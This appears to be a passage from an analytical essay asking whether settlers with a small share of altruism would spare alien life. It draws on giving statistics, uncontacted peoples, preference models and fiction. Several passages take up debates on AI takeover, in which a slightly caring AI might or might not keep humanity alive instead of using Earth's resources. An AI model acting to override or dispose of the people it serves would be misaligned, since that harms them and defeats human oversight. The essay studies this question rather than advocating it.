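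A small share of altruism would not be enough to spare an alien civilization that is already expanding if settlers had to give up territory they could otherwise take. The civilization's survival would then depend mostly on its own strength and on what it could offer or threaten. Racing and population growth could endanger every kind of alien, because settlers under that pressure may have nothing to spare, even for a planet that needs very little. Microbes and animals would be the most exposed, since they cannot negotiate or deter an attack.

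## How much do people give to those who cannot repay them?

Premise 3 requires humans or their successors to give weak others at least *f*, the fraction of resources needed to spare alien life. Christiano puts humanity's share at well over a millionth. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he adds that most people and societies would spend much more than a trillionth on many goals, such as preserving the environment, not killing people they mostly don't care about, helping aliens, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He notes that a trillionth is about $100 a year for all of humanity.

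His arithmetic is right. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion, so a trillionth is $118 and a millionth is $118 million, or between one and two cents per person. If every star were like the Sun and had a planet like Earth, leaving all those planets their sunlight would be like giving up $53,000 of that output a year. Leaving whole systems alone would be like giving up $118 million a year if one star in a million had life, and $1.2 trillion if one in a hundred did.

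A trillionth comes to $118, which a single person could pay, so humanity would give that much even if nearly everyone were heartless. A millionth is harder to reach, and whether people give that much depends on what counts as giving. Their total giving includes gifts to their own church or old school, but aliens would depend on generosity to strangers who are nothing like the giver. If settlers wanted an inhabited planet's star, that generosity would also have to persist when someone could profit from harming the aliens.

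### Total generosity

The Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 60,000 people in 105 countries. On average, they had given away 1% of their income in the past year, to charities, for religious reasons or directly to people in need. The average was 0.6% in Europe, 1.6% in Africa and 2.8% in Nigeria, the most generous country. The foundation calculates these shares from self-reported pay and donations. Respondents may exaggerate their giving, but they would have to exaggerate it ten thousandfold for the true share to be a millionth of income.

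Particular kinds of giving also total far more than a millionth. Gifts to American charities from individuals, foundations, companies and wills rose to $617.20 billion in 2025, about 2% of the country's output, according to Giving USA (2026). Governments' foreign aid was $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of the donor countries' national income, according to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026). UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) counts $220 billion spent in 2023 on protecting, restoring and sustainably managing ecosystems, including $82.2 billion of governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes.

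The table gives each sum as a share of that year's world output. The last column shows how rare life would have to be for humans to leave every inhabited system alone by giving up the same share of all reachable resources.

| Spending | Amount per year | Share of world output | Enough for whole systems if life is rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charitable giving, all causes | $617 billion | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 1 star in 190 |
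| Protecting and managing nature | $220 billion | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 490 |
| Official foreign aid | $174 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 680 |
| Governments' domestic biodiversity spending | $82 billion | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,300 |
| US giving to international causes | $33 billion | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 3,600 |
| US giving to environment and animals | $25 billion | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 4,800 |

Even the smallest of these shares is about two hundred times one millionth, and hundreds of thousands of times the share needed to provide sunlight. For these shares to be enough to leave each inhabited system a region of a thousand stars, life would have to be a thousand times rarer than the last column shows.

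Some of this money has little to do with kindness. Governments also give aid to gain influence, and the OECD's total includes what they spend on refugees within their own borders. UNEP's total includes $66.3 billion for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, which people support largely because they need food and timber. But Christiano's claim can hold even if most of the money is given for other reasons. If only a thousandth of official aid came from concern for the recipients, that part would be more than a millionth of world output. The figures also leave out restraint, such as when someone turns down a profitable deal because it would hurt a stranger.

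Generosity can also fall quickly. Official aid shrank by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record, and the United States cut its aid by 56.9%. The OECD expects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026. Even if aid kept shrinking by 23.1% a year and donors' incomes stayed the same, it would take about 30 years to fall to a millionth of those incomes.

### Would richer people give more?

Settlers with billions of galaxies would be much richer than anyone alive, so present-day giving is a guide to theirs only if the share people give doesn't collapse as wealth grows. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines giving by billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. If they earned a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income.

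This is higher than the worldwide average of 1%, but that average is a share of take-home pay, while the billionaires' figure is a share of the $800 billion their fortunes are assumed to earn. If their fortunes earned a 10% return, the figure would be 3%, and as a share of their wealth it is 0.3% a year.

Moorhouse and MacAskill asked whether very rich people would spend most of their money on others, as one might expect once they had everything they wanted for themselves. They take the 6% as weak evidence against this, since billionaires already have far more than they can enjoy and still keep nearly all of it. They also think that richer people within rich countries may give a smaller share of their money. The Charities Aid Foundation (2025) found a similar pattern between countries, with people in low-income countries giving 1.45% of their income on average and people in high-income countries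 giving 0.7%. Differences in religion, taxes or community life might explain this better than wealth itself.

Premise 3 requires much less than Moorhouse and MacAskill were looking for. It doesn't matter to the aliens whether rich settlers give 6% or 60%, as long as the share stays above *f*. People in rich countries give roughly half the share that people in poor countries do, and that share would have to halve about thirteen more times to reach a millionth. These figures don't rule that out for people a trillion times richer, but it would take a much steeper decline than anyone has observed.

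### Generosity to strangers unlike us

A large budget for kindness can still leave a particular group with nothing. If only a fraction *s* of *k*, humanity's share for weak others, goes to sparing aliens, the condition for sparing them becomes

*k* × *s* ≥ *f*

With *k* at 1% and *f* at a millionth, *s* has to be at least one part in ten thousand. People don't divide their gifts evenly, and for most conceivable causes *s* is zero. If they did divide them evenly, the minimum would be easy to reach. Splitting 1% of everything equally among a million causes would give each one 10⁻⁸, which is still about twenty times what it takes to leave a planet at every Sun-like star its sunlight.

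People mostly give close to home. In the Charities Aid Foundation's 2026 survey, 56% of respondents were likely to support charities that work locally and 55% those that work nationally, but only 22% those that work across many countries. Religion was the most popular cause. People give nearly three times as much in countries where more than 80% feel they belong to their local community as in countries where few do. If a sense of belonging makes people generous, they would probably be less generous to alien life. Americans are among the world's largest donors, and about 5% of their giving goes to international causes and 4% to the environment and animals.

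Governments also favour some recipients over others. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in aid in 2025, including money from European Union institutions. That was more than donor governments gave directly to all of the least developed countries combined. Poverty alone doesn't explain the difference. There were good reasons to help Ukraine, but the donors also had their own security to consider.

Aliens might get more help than most distant strangers, at least at first. The first alien civilization anyone found would be famous, and some people would very likely want to protect it. The ten-thousandth planet of algae would not get the same publicity, so fewer people might want to protect it.

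Asking people whether humanity should leave alien life alone would reveal little about *s*, because respondents give up nothing by saying yes. The Charities Aid Foundation's survey is more informative because it asks about money people have already given. The poll's wording would also matter a lot, since "alien life" could make one respondent think of bacteria and another of an invasion. A poll could still show which way people lean. Christiano argues that when sparing someone takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against their survival matters more than the resources do. If he is right, it would be worth knowing how many people would want aliens gone or changed, even without knowing how strongly they felt.

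### When someone profits from the harm

Donation totals don't subtract the harm that the same people pay for, as when someone gives to an animal charity and also buys factory-farmed chicken. UNEP tries to count both kinds of spending for nature. It finds that $220 billion went to protecting and managing nature in 2023, while $7.3 trillion financed activities that directly damage it, more than 30 times as much. About $2.4 trillion of the harmful finance was public subsidies, mainly for fossil fuels, farming and water use, and the rest was private investment in industries such as energy and basic materials.

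People spent the $7.3 trillion to get electricity, food and metal, not to hurt nature, and most of them would probably have accepted a harmless way to get these at the same price. But a society can spend 0.2% of its output on protecting something and still destroy a lot of it as a by-product of getting things people want more.

Peoples who live without outside contact are a closer parallel to aliens. They are few and weak, ask only to be left alone, and cannot repay anyone. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries. More than 95% of them live in the Amazon, including 124 in Brazil. They know outsiders exist and choose to avoid them, often because of what happened to earlier generations. Some mark their borders with crossed spears or leave traps on the paths.

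The law largely favors uncontacted peoples. Survival International reads international law as requiring outsiders to get a people's free and informed consent before they do anything on its land. Since an uncontacted people cannot give consent, all such activity is illegal under this reading. National laws vary, and are generally stronger in South America than in Asia and the Pacific. In a strong example of sparing strangers, Brazil fully recognized the Massaco territory in 1998 for an uncontacted people whom no outsider had yet seen, based on traces they had left in the forest.

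Yet Survival International finds that every one of the 196 groups faces at least one threat, and that almost half could be wiped out within ten years. Loggers threaten nearly 65% of them, miners more than 40%, drug gangs more than 30% and agribusiness more than 20%. At least 38 groups are in the way of government-sponsored roads, dams, ports and other projects. Missionaries, who want to help, are trying to reach more than one group in six.

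The intruders can kill without meaning to, because uncontacted peoples have no immunity to common diseases. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80% of a people after contact. Some intruders also kill on purpose. In 1964, gunmen sent by local colonists murdered at least 60 of the Juma people in Brazil. Three years later, missionaries made contact with a group of survivors and brought more disease. Three Juma women are still alive.

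Survival International is a campaigning organization, and its ten-year warning is a forecast of what happens if nobody acts. Its count also depends on how much evidence one demands. It was "at least 70" in 2000 and has risen largely because outsiders have better information. PBS's *Without stronger protections uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* repeats the warning without separate evidence, but it reports a plausible explanation for why governments do so little. Critics say governments see these peoples as politically marginal, since they don't vote and often live on land that loggers, miners and oil companies want.

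Another way to avoid protecting someone is to deny that they exist. Survival International reports that Alan García, then president of Peru, claimed in 2007 that environmentalists opposed to oil drilling had invented the uncontacted Amazonian. It also reports that Brazilian officials under Jair Bolsonaro suppressed evidence of uncontacted people in the Ituna Itatá territory so that ranchers could have it. Settlers who wanted an inhabited planet could likewise deny that anything lived there, which would be easier if the life were microbial. Astronomers with no stake in the answer already disagree about whether there are signs of life on K2-18 b.

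Christiano's list of things that humanity would pay more than a trillionth for includes "avoiding killing people who we mostly don't care about." Humanity does pay for this, through laws, protection officers and charities, and many of these peoples would probably be gone if it didn't. Much of the killing happens anyway, because loggers are much closer to these peoples than most of those who care about them. The world could easily do without the mahogany, but that won't stop someone who can make a year's income from a stand of it.

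But the comparison is unfair to Christiano in one respect, because leaving uncontacted peoples alone takes far more than a millionth of what humanity has. In Brazil, 88 of the groups and their Indigenous neighbours live on 75 million hectares of recognized Indigenous land, about half a percent of the Earth's land. A fairer test might be North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, which is about the size of Manhattan, or 0.4 millionths of the Earth's land, and has no neighbours who could use a road through it. Its inhabitants shoot arrows at almost everyone who comes near. The Indian authorities occasionally attempted contact from the 1960s until the late 1990s, and the islanders have since killed two fishermen whose boat drifted ashore and a missionary who came to convert them. The islanders still have their island and, from a distance, appear to be in excellent health.

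## Does caring a little mean giving up a little?

Christiano measures kindness as a share of resources, so by definition a slightly kind agent gives up a small share. But people can care about something without ever giving up anything for it. Whether someone who cares faintly about aliens would give up a little for them or nothing at all depends on what else that person wants and how they weigh competing wants.

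### Peaches and apples

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, argued that an AI with very little motivation to keep humans alive might still do it, because it would lose only a tiny fraction of its resources. A commenter replied that caring slightly about something does not imply giving it a slight share. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time or setting aside 1% of the pantry for them. A taste for variety could lead someone to buy apples too, but a shopper who ranks them tenth may be satisfied with the top five fruits. The commenter supposed that preserving Earth would require the AI to give up one galaxy out of a billion. That galaxy would contain a hundred billion suns, and an AI that slightly preferred to keep Earth might much prefer to use them for something else.

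The shopper has a reason to buy an apple, but always has a better reason to buy a peach. This differs from Yudkowsky's objection, in which Bernard Arnault has no reason to give away $77.

Greenblatt answered that he would call the shopper's attitude a slight preference. By slight caring he meant being willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources on something, even after learning that one is extremely rich and could buy a great deal else with the same sum. He agreed that an AI might prefer to keep Earth but not do so, because the preference was too weak to outweigh a galaxy. He said he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety, and he thought slight caring in his sense was natural, though not guaranteed.

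The reply makes the argument consistent, but the whole dispute now depends on which kind of caring people have. Another commenter pointed out that showing that sparing someone takes few resources doesn't settle this. An agent with the right kind of concern would then be very likely to spare them, but that is no evidence that the agent has that kind of concern. The agent might instead ask what the best use of each block of resources would be, and find every time that some other use is better than sparing someone.

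Greenblatt also described people who would give up a fixed amount of value for something, and therefore a smaller fraction of what they have as they get richer. Such people could still protect aliens if this meant giving up a fixed amount, such as the light that falls on one planet. They would be less willing to delay the whole expansion, because a delay loses a fraction of everything, and that loss grows with the total. The commenter's objection is therefore more serious for humans facing an AI that starts from Earth than for aliens whose planet the settlers can pass by.

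### One owner, four kinds of preference

Suppose an agent owns 10¹¹ star systems, about as many as a large galaxy has, and one in a thousand, or 100 million, is inhabited. For now, sparing a system means leaving all of it alone. The agent values sparing one inhabited system at 0.05, where 1 is the value of having a single system to use.

If the agent has linear preferences, every system it uses is worth 1, however many it already has. Each time it spares one, it loses 1 and gains 0.05, so it spares none, no matter how wealthy it is. If it spared all 100 million, it would lose 100 million and gain only 5 million.

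A linear agent can give up an enormous amount in absolute terms. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the matter needed to keep a person minimally comfortable at a hundred times the person's weight, and estimated how much computing could be done with it instead. By that estimate, each second of the person's life would use up computing that would take all of today's computers about three billion years. An agent that values computing linearly would count that loss in full, even though the matter is a tiny part of the universe.

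An agent with fixed-share preferences devotes a constant fraction of its resources to a goal, however much the goal requires. If the fraction is a millionth, the agent sets aside 100,000 systems and spares 100,000 of the 100 million inhabited ones. The other 99.9% are lost, although the agent is kind in exactly Christiano's sense. To spare them all at this rate, it would need to set aside a thousandth of its resources.

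If private use has diminishing returns, the agent might value having *x* systems at √*x*. The first system is then worth 1, but one more system is worth only about

1 / (2√*x*)

For an agent with 10¹¹ systems, using the last one adds only 1.6 millionths of a unit of private value. Sparing a system is worth 0.05, over 30,000 times as much, so the agent spares all 100 million, losing about 158 units of private value and gaining 5 million from sparing them. An owner of fifty systems would spare none, because the fiftieth is worth about 0.07 to use. The two values are equal at a hundred systems, and anyone who owns more than that begins to spare.

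This result depends on each spared planet being worth 0.05, no matter how many the agent has already spared. If sparing also had diminishing returns, so that *s* spared systems were worth 0.05√*s*, the agent would want to spare one system for every 400 it used. That would still cover all 100 million. But with the ratio from the fruit example, where an apple is worth a hundredth of a peach, the agent would want to spare only one for every 10,000 it used, which would save about a tenth of the 100 million. That proportion would not change if the agent grew richer.

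An agent with a rule against killing spares all 100 million without calculating what it gives up. It would do the same if every second system were inhabited, although it would then give up half of what it owns. Greenblatt thinks that many people have something like this rule. He writes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone means giving up so little. The last condition suggests that some of them would break the rule if keeping it meant giving up enough. A mind that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no such rule, because it has no reason to favour whoever is already using the matter.

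A rule against killing can also protect less than it seems to, since it does not forbid moving a civilization into a shelter and taking its planet.

### The price of an apple

The shopper ignores apples only if an apple costs about as much as a peach. If apples cost a millionth of a cent, anyone who liked them at all would take some home. The same is true of planets, because leaving an Earth-like planet its sunlight takes only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the output of a star like the Sun. The agent could leave all 100 million planets their sunlight by giving up less than a twentieth of one star's output. The table shows how many inhabited planets each agent spares under the two assumptions about how much it must give up per planet.

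| Kind of preference | Sparing takes the whole system | Sparing takes only sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | all 100 million |
| Fixed share of a millionth | 100,000 | all 100 million |
| Diminishing returns on private use | all 100 million | all 100 million |
| Rule against killing | all 100 million | all 100 million |

Even the linear agent spares everyone if sparing a planet takes the smaller amount of resources, since it gains 0.05 from each planet and loses less than a billionth. It would refuse only if it valued a living planet at less than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a star system. If it also wanted the planet's matter, the threshold would be about three millionths, the ratio of Earth's mass to the Sun's.

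A linear agent compares what it would give up by sparing a planet with the value it places on that planet. The planet's small size can therefore make the agent willing to spare it, but the size of the universe has no effect on the decision. The original argument does not separate these two facts, because it divides what is given up by everything within reach. That fraction matters for an agent that devotes a fixed share of its resources to altruism.

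The objection is therefore strongest where sparing a planet means giving up a lot. If settlers can dismantle stars and want to, leaving a planet its sunlight means giving up nearly the whole system, and a linear agent who values a living planet at a twentieth of a star will take the star. The same happens if the aliens need neighbouring stars to expand into. Someone who cares only slightly may also value the planet at less than a twentieth of a star. A person who valued a planet of microbes at a trillionth of a star would not leave it even the light that falls on it.

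### A share as a bargain

People today often behave like the fixed-share agent, even though it seems the oddest of the four because it ignores what its money can buy. Forethought's essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that people who learn that some charities do huge amounts of good per dollar very rarely shift money from private spending to charity. They seem to keep a roughly fixed budget for doing good.

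People may simply be making a mistake when they respond to a problem in much the same way whether it affects a thousand victims or a million. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes found it very hard to believe that a superintelligence would have this habit, because an agent that ignored quantities in general would be bad at many other things. Settlers with excellent advisers might also lose the habit, but nobody can say whether they would then give more or stop giving.

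There is, however, a way to arrive at a fixed share without any mistake. Forethought models a person as two sub-agents, one of which cares only about private goods and the other only about widely shared ones, and lets them bargain over the person's money. The standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the split that maximizes the product of what each side gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose both parts value resources linearly, the person's wealth is *W*, and the altruistic part receives *g*. If the altruistic part has a small bargaining weight *k* and the private part has the remaining 1 − *k*, the split maximizes

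(*W* − *g*)^(1−*k*) × *g*^*k*

This is largest when *k*/*g* = (1 − *k*)/(*W* − *g*), which gives *g* = *kW*. The altruistic part therefore gets the fraction *k* of the person's wealth, however large that wealth is. With equal weights it would get half, and with a weight of one in a million it would get a millionth. This fits Christiano's second reading of kindness, in which the share is the fraction of a divided mind that is kind.

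Although each part is linear, the person as a whole doesn't behave like the linear agent in the example. The private part would always gain from one more star, but it has to leave the other part something, because without a deal neither gets anything.

The result depends on both parts having the same form of utility. Forethought notes that if the private part's utility is logarithmic and the altruistic part's is linear, the altruistic share rises with wealth. For example, if private use of *x* systems is worth ln(1 + *x*) and the parts have equal weight, a person with 100 systems would keep 23% for private use, and a person with 10¹¹ would keep about 4%.

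In this model, the altruistic part of a person bargains only over what that person spends, regardless of what others spend on the same cause. The person would therefore keep paying to spare an inhabited planet even if others were likely to pay instead, which should also make the aliens slightly safer.

It is less clear why a mind would keep to the bargain, since a private part a million times stronger than its partner might override it. The commenter who told the story of the peaches accepted that relative caring describes some human behaviour well, and "parliaments" of sub-agents too, but thought it a poor fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. The evidence on humans is at least compatible with relative caring. The shares of income that rich and poor people give away differ by about a factor of two, which is hard to explain if they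 are all linear agents, who should give either nothing or everything beyond their needs.

### Will abundance make people generous?

The √*x* agent begins to spare planets once it owns more than a hundred systems. A more general version of this reasoning predicts that very rich people will be very altruistic. Most people have both private and altruistic wants, and private wants usually saturate much faster. While people are poor, they spend nearly everything on themselves, but once they are rich enough, they value giving another unit of resources to a cause they care about more than spending it on themselves. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill follow the argument to its limit, where even a weak preference for promoting the good would lead an extremely rich person to spend almost everything on it.

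Moorhouse and MacAskill object that non-altruistic wants can also be linear. A person could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Someone could collect galaxies for their own sake, or build ever more shrines to themselves. Others may want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rival has, a want that never saturates while the rival keeps building. Ideological wants can be just as hard to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most resources will go to whichever wants diminish most slowly, and that these may have nothing to do with altruism. They still expect the altruistic share to rise somewhat.

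One linear want is enough to make the √*x* agent stop sparing inhabited systems. Suppose it also likes shrines, and each system it fills with them is worth 0.1. It will use 25 systems for its ordinary wants, because each one after that would add less than 0.1, and turn every other system into shrines, including all 100 million inhabited ones. Forethought gives a similar example with money. A single ruler with $100 trillion has ordinary needs with diminishing returns, a linear wish for simulations of himself, and a very weak linear wish for a good that everyone values. He spends $400 on his needs and the rest on simulations. He spends nothing on that good because he cares about simulations five billion times as much.

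If the shrines were worth 0.01 per system instead, the agent would spare every inhabited planet before building any shrines. So if sparing a planet means giving up its whole system, the aliens' fate depends on whether the agent has *any* linear want that is worth more per system than sparing them. It hardly matters how many ordinary wants the agent has satisfied.

An altruist who wants to fill space with happy lives, and who values each system filled with them at more than 0.05, will treat an inhabited system as the shrine-builder does. So even if the abundance argument is right that wealth flows towards altruism, that may not protect anyone who already lives on a planet that altruists could put to better use.

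Forethought gives several reasons to take linear wants seriously, some of them philosophical. If the value of doing good here does not depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies or in the past, then, given some standard assumptions, that value must grow in proportion to the number of lives at a given level of wellbeing. Even someone who thinks goodness has diminishing returns across the whole universe will treat their own contribution as roughly linear if the universe contains far more than they can affect, since a short stretch of a gentle curve is almost straight.

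A more practical reason concerns who ends up owning distant space. People whose wants saturate have little use for a remote galaxy, especially one that somebody else may already occupy, so they would gladly trade their claim to it for something safe near Earth. People with linear wants, for whom one more star is always worth having, would accept that trade. If Forethought is right about this, aliens are most likely to meet people with linear wants, because the majority would stay near Earth.

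Patience could have a similar effect. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who care about others far in the future have reason to save and invest, so altruists may come to own a growing share of all resources. But a patient person who just wanted to own more galaxies would have the same reason to save.

### A want that can be satisfied

Sparing the aliens who already exist takes a limited amount of resources, whereas shrines and happy lives can absorb any amount. Once an agent has left alone all 100 million inhabited systems in the example, it has no more aliens to spare, and it still has 99.9% of its systems for everything else it wants. One utility function that Forethought considers rises steadily up to a threshold and then stops rising. Concern for existing aliens could take this form, with the threshold set by how many there are.

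This limit makes it possible to care a great deal about each planet without giving up much overall. If the linear agent valued sparing a system at 2 instead of 0.05, it would spare all 100 million, but this would take only a thousandth of its resources. If it placed a value of 2 on each system full of happy strangers, it would give away everything. Low total giving is therefore weak evidence that people would value an alien civilization at less than the star it lives around, because they may care about it intensely but rarely have to give anything up for it.

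It also makes sparing easier to agree to. A shrine-builder that gives in to a kinder part of its mind on this one point knows in advance that it will lose at most a thousandth of its shrines. If it promised to fund all worthy causes, its losses would have no such limit.

But a limit does not by itself make the concern any stronger. The agent who values each planet at 0.05 and a system of its own at 1 still spares none, however few there are. The limit is also low only if life is rare, and it would be higher if the aliens wanted to expand.

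Even if every planet with alien life is spared at first, the owner of its star can change its mind later. The commenter who wrote about peaches made a related point with a model of a noisy chooser, which usually picks the option it values more but sometimes picks the other. In the simplest version, the chance of each option is proportional to the exponential of its value. A chooser that values using a system at 1 and sparing it at 0.05 will spare it 28% of the time if it chooses once. If it has to confirm the choice ten times, and a single lapse is irreversible, the chance falls to about three in a million. A slight preference that shows up clearly in a survey could therefore have almost no effect on what a civilization does over many generations.

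Agents can also fail to act on a small concern because they never get around to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are very bad at pursuing tiny aims that need few resources but differ from everything else they are doing, because even a trivial aim takes up somebody's attention. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would fail to keep humans alive for this reason. Settlers could avoid both problems by deciding once and making the decision hard to reverse. If each self-copying probe carried an instruction to skip inhabited systems, every copy would inherit it, and no one would have to remember the aliens or weigh sparing them against gaining another star.

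## Would people who cared leave aliens alone?

An instruction to skip inhabited systems protects aliens only if the people who send the probes want to leave them alone. Premise 4 assumes that people who cared about aliens would want this. But people who care about others often try to improve them, rescue them or stop them from behaving badly. Interfering with one planet might take hardly more resources than leaving it alone, so even a slight wish to interfere could lead someone to do it.

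### Teaching fish the meaning of friendship

Christiano and Soares argued about this in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano claimed that people care a little about weak creatures getting what they actually want. Soares doubted it, and gave fish as an example. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could instead spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship.

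He expected people to treat a young alien civilization similarly. He guessed that they would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than grant their wishes or leave them to mature by themselves. In his view, people may be kind in the everyday sense but not in Christiano's, because they also want to influence what the creatures they help become.

If Soares is right, a bigger budget for kindness would not help. Someone might set aside a millionth of everything for aliens and be willing to let them have what they want, yet use none of it that way because a slightly different project seems better. Soares considered the reply that a rich civilization could copy the aliens, then grant one copy's wishes and teach the other, but he was sceptical that people would bother.

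Christiano replied that ordinary people pay attention to how others receive their help, and that most would try something else if the creatures strongly disliked the proposed help. He allowed that some utilitarians might, without reflection, "help" in a way that the recipients found as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual. In practice, he wrote, people trying to respect someone's preferences often use ideas like autonomy and self-determination.

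Soares was more worried about aliens who don't object. Their preferences might not be very consistent, so they could agree to every step in a series of changes and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers, who might commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy if somebody gave them the power. He thought the helpers would have to avoid this by working out what the aliens would want if they were wiser, and would be tempted to bias the answer towards friendship.

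Christiano thought this standard was too high. He was asking only whether the aliens would end up with something they considered as bad as death, and people can avoid that without knowing what the aliens would want after perfect reflection. Another commenter pointed out that anyone afraid of ruining the aliens by giving them power or wisdom can choose not to give them any.

That seems right, and it makes premise 4 more plausible for cautious people. A parent has to make decisions for a baby, but the aliens were managing before the settlers arrived. However, leaving the aliens alone appeals only to people who see their own interference as a risk. Someone sure that friendship is good for everybody would see no reason to hold back.

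The treatment of uncontacted peoples gives some support to both sides. Laws that require their consent show the kind of respect Christiano describes, but missionaries keep trying to reach them.

### Animals that suffer

Settlers may be more reluctant to leave a planet alone if its animals are suffering. On Earth, the vast majority of sentient wild animals die before adulthood, often from hunger, disease or injury, according to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* (2025). O'Brien argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022) that this follows from how natural selection works, so we should expect suffering to prevail wherever sentient animals evolve. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* suggests this is partly because pain steers animals away from danger, and some evidence indicates that punishment guides behaviour more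 effectively than reward.

In *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, the philosopher David Pearce (2025) considers what it would take to help such animals. One option is "retirement", or ending the biosphere, which he regards as politically unacceptable. The other is "reprogramming" it so that its animals no longer suffer. This might resemble his plans for Earth, where people would edit predators' genes so that they ate plants, limit births with contraceptives and engineered genes, and use AI to watch over every cubic metre of the planet. Pearce thinks only AI could carry out rescues elsewhere, because human spacefaring is unrealistic. But he thinks digital computers can never be conscious, and he asks how they could tell which creatures were.

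In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) likes the idea of rescue missions but doubts that humanity would support them. Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and others would not want to use the energy unless they planned to mine the planets anyway. Most alien life would probably be something like bacteria or plants, and even intelligent aliens might lack the emotions that people care about. Pearce, too, expects immense opposition to his plans for Earth, since most people still see nature as something to preserve. A campaign against alien ecosystems therefore seems fairly unlikely, at least while people think as they do now.

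People who want to reduce suffering may also have more urgent concerns than alien wildlife. Tomasik points out that settlers could use the starlight that misses a planet to run far more minds than live on it. A planet like Earth catches only about one part in two billion of its star's light. If that same fraction of the settlers' computing caused as much suffering per unit of energy as the planet's life does, it would double the suffering in the system.

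Believing that wild animals have bad lives does not commit anyone to killing them. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* opposes creating new wild ecosystems but rejects the inference that we should eliminate existing ones. Similarly, people can think it's wrong to conceive a child they plan to abandon without wanting to kill orphans. Besides, most animals seem to want to avoid death.

But settlers can destroy a biosphere without deciding to kill anything, by building a swarm around its star and leaving no gap for light to reach the planet. To prevent this, somebody must want the animals to go on living, and concern about suffering may not lead them to want that. One commenter on Soares's post would spend a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming, but would not "bat an eyelid" at a future with no chickens. Someone with that attitude might never harm an alien animal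 on purpose but still see no reason to give up starlight for it.

It is also unclear whether most wild lives are bad. Commenters on *Wild animal welfare in the far future* asked what would change if wild nature were good on balance, and whether a focus on suffering reduces life to pleasure and pain. Even people who agree to weigh pleasure against suffering may weigh them differently. Some may think a turtle's enjoyment of its food makes up for the early deaths of most of its siblings, while others may think no amount of pleasure could make up for the worst agony.

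This uncertainty is a reason to wait. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that people can decide not to seed a planet and change their minds later, but they probably can't undo seeding it. Ending an alien biosphere would be even harder to undo. Settlers who left it alone could study the animals first, although any suffering would continue in the meantime.

### Aliens who do terrible things

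Settlers who would tolerate cruelty among animals might not tolerate it in a civilization. Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), written partly to illustrate points about the nature of ethics, explores such a case. In its opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets crystalline, insect-like aliens who eat their own children and whose word for "good" means eating children. A parent may have a hundred children, only one of whom can survive. The children have full-sized brains, can talk, and scream as the adults eat them. The aliens have the technology to have fewer children but refuse to use it because they regard this sacrifice as the central truth of life.

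The crew can't easily argue the aliens, whom they call Babyeaters, out of the practice. The ship's expert on alien psychology expects that if the Babyeaters ever came to see it as wrong, they would exterminate themselves, because they have no concept of forgiveness. The humans do not want the Babyeaters' planet or star, but within a day some of the crew are close to fury.

By the third chapter, *The Super Happy People (3/8)*, the crew have decided they can accept neither leaving the Babyeaters alone nor exterminating them. They want to respect the aliens' choices, but the children are unwilling victims. Rescuing the children would only postpone the problem, since they would grow up wanting to eat their own children.

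The humans explain this to a second alien species, the Superhappies, who are far more powerful than humans. The Superhappies can feel what others feel, and they want to free humans from pain as well as stop the Babyeaters. They would even change themselves to adopt some of the other two species' values. The humans are now in the position of the weaker species in Christiano's scene, facing visitors who care about them a great deal and won't leave them alone.

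Readers disagreed about what the humans should do. In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, several wanted to blow up a star to keep the Superhappies away from humanity. One suggested killing off the Babyeaters. Another asked why anyone should interfere with them, since "We don't desire to modify lions to eat vegetables", and a third thought that all three species should put up with one another. A later commenter expected that real people would condemn the Babyeaters loudly and do nothing. These are a few people's reactions to a story, so they are weak evidence of how common each attitude is. But if any of the more violent proposals had enough support among settlers, caring about the victims would not be enough to keep the aliens safe.

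A commenter on Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover proposed a harder case, in which the inhabitants of an imaginary planet are conscious and have many different desires. Most of them believe that the best possible future is to build a superintelligent machine that makes as many paperclips as it can, and to die and become paperclips themselves, along with their children. The children could learn to enjoy other things if they were raised differently, but the inhabitants would object strongly if anyone tried to stop them. They would not accept paperclips made elsewhere as compensation, just as people would not agree to become paperclips in return for a utopia on another planet. The commenter predicted that a significant faction of humanity would demand violent intervention.

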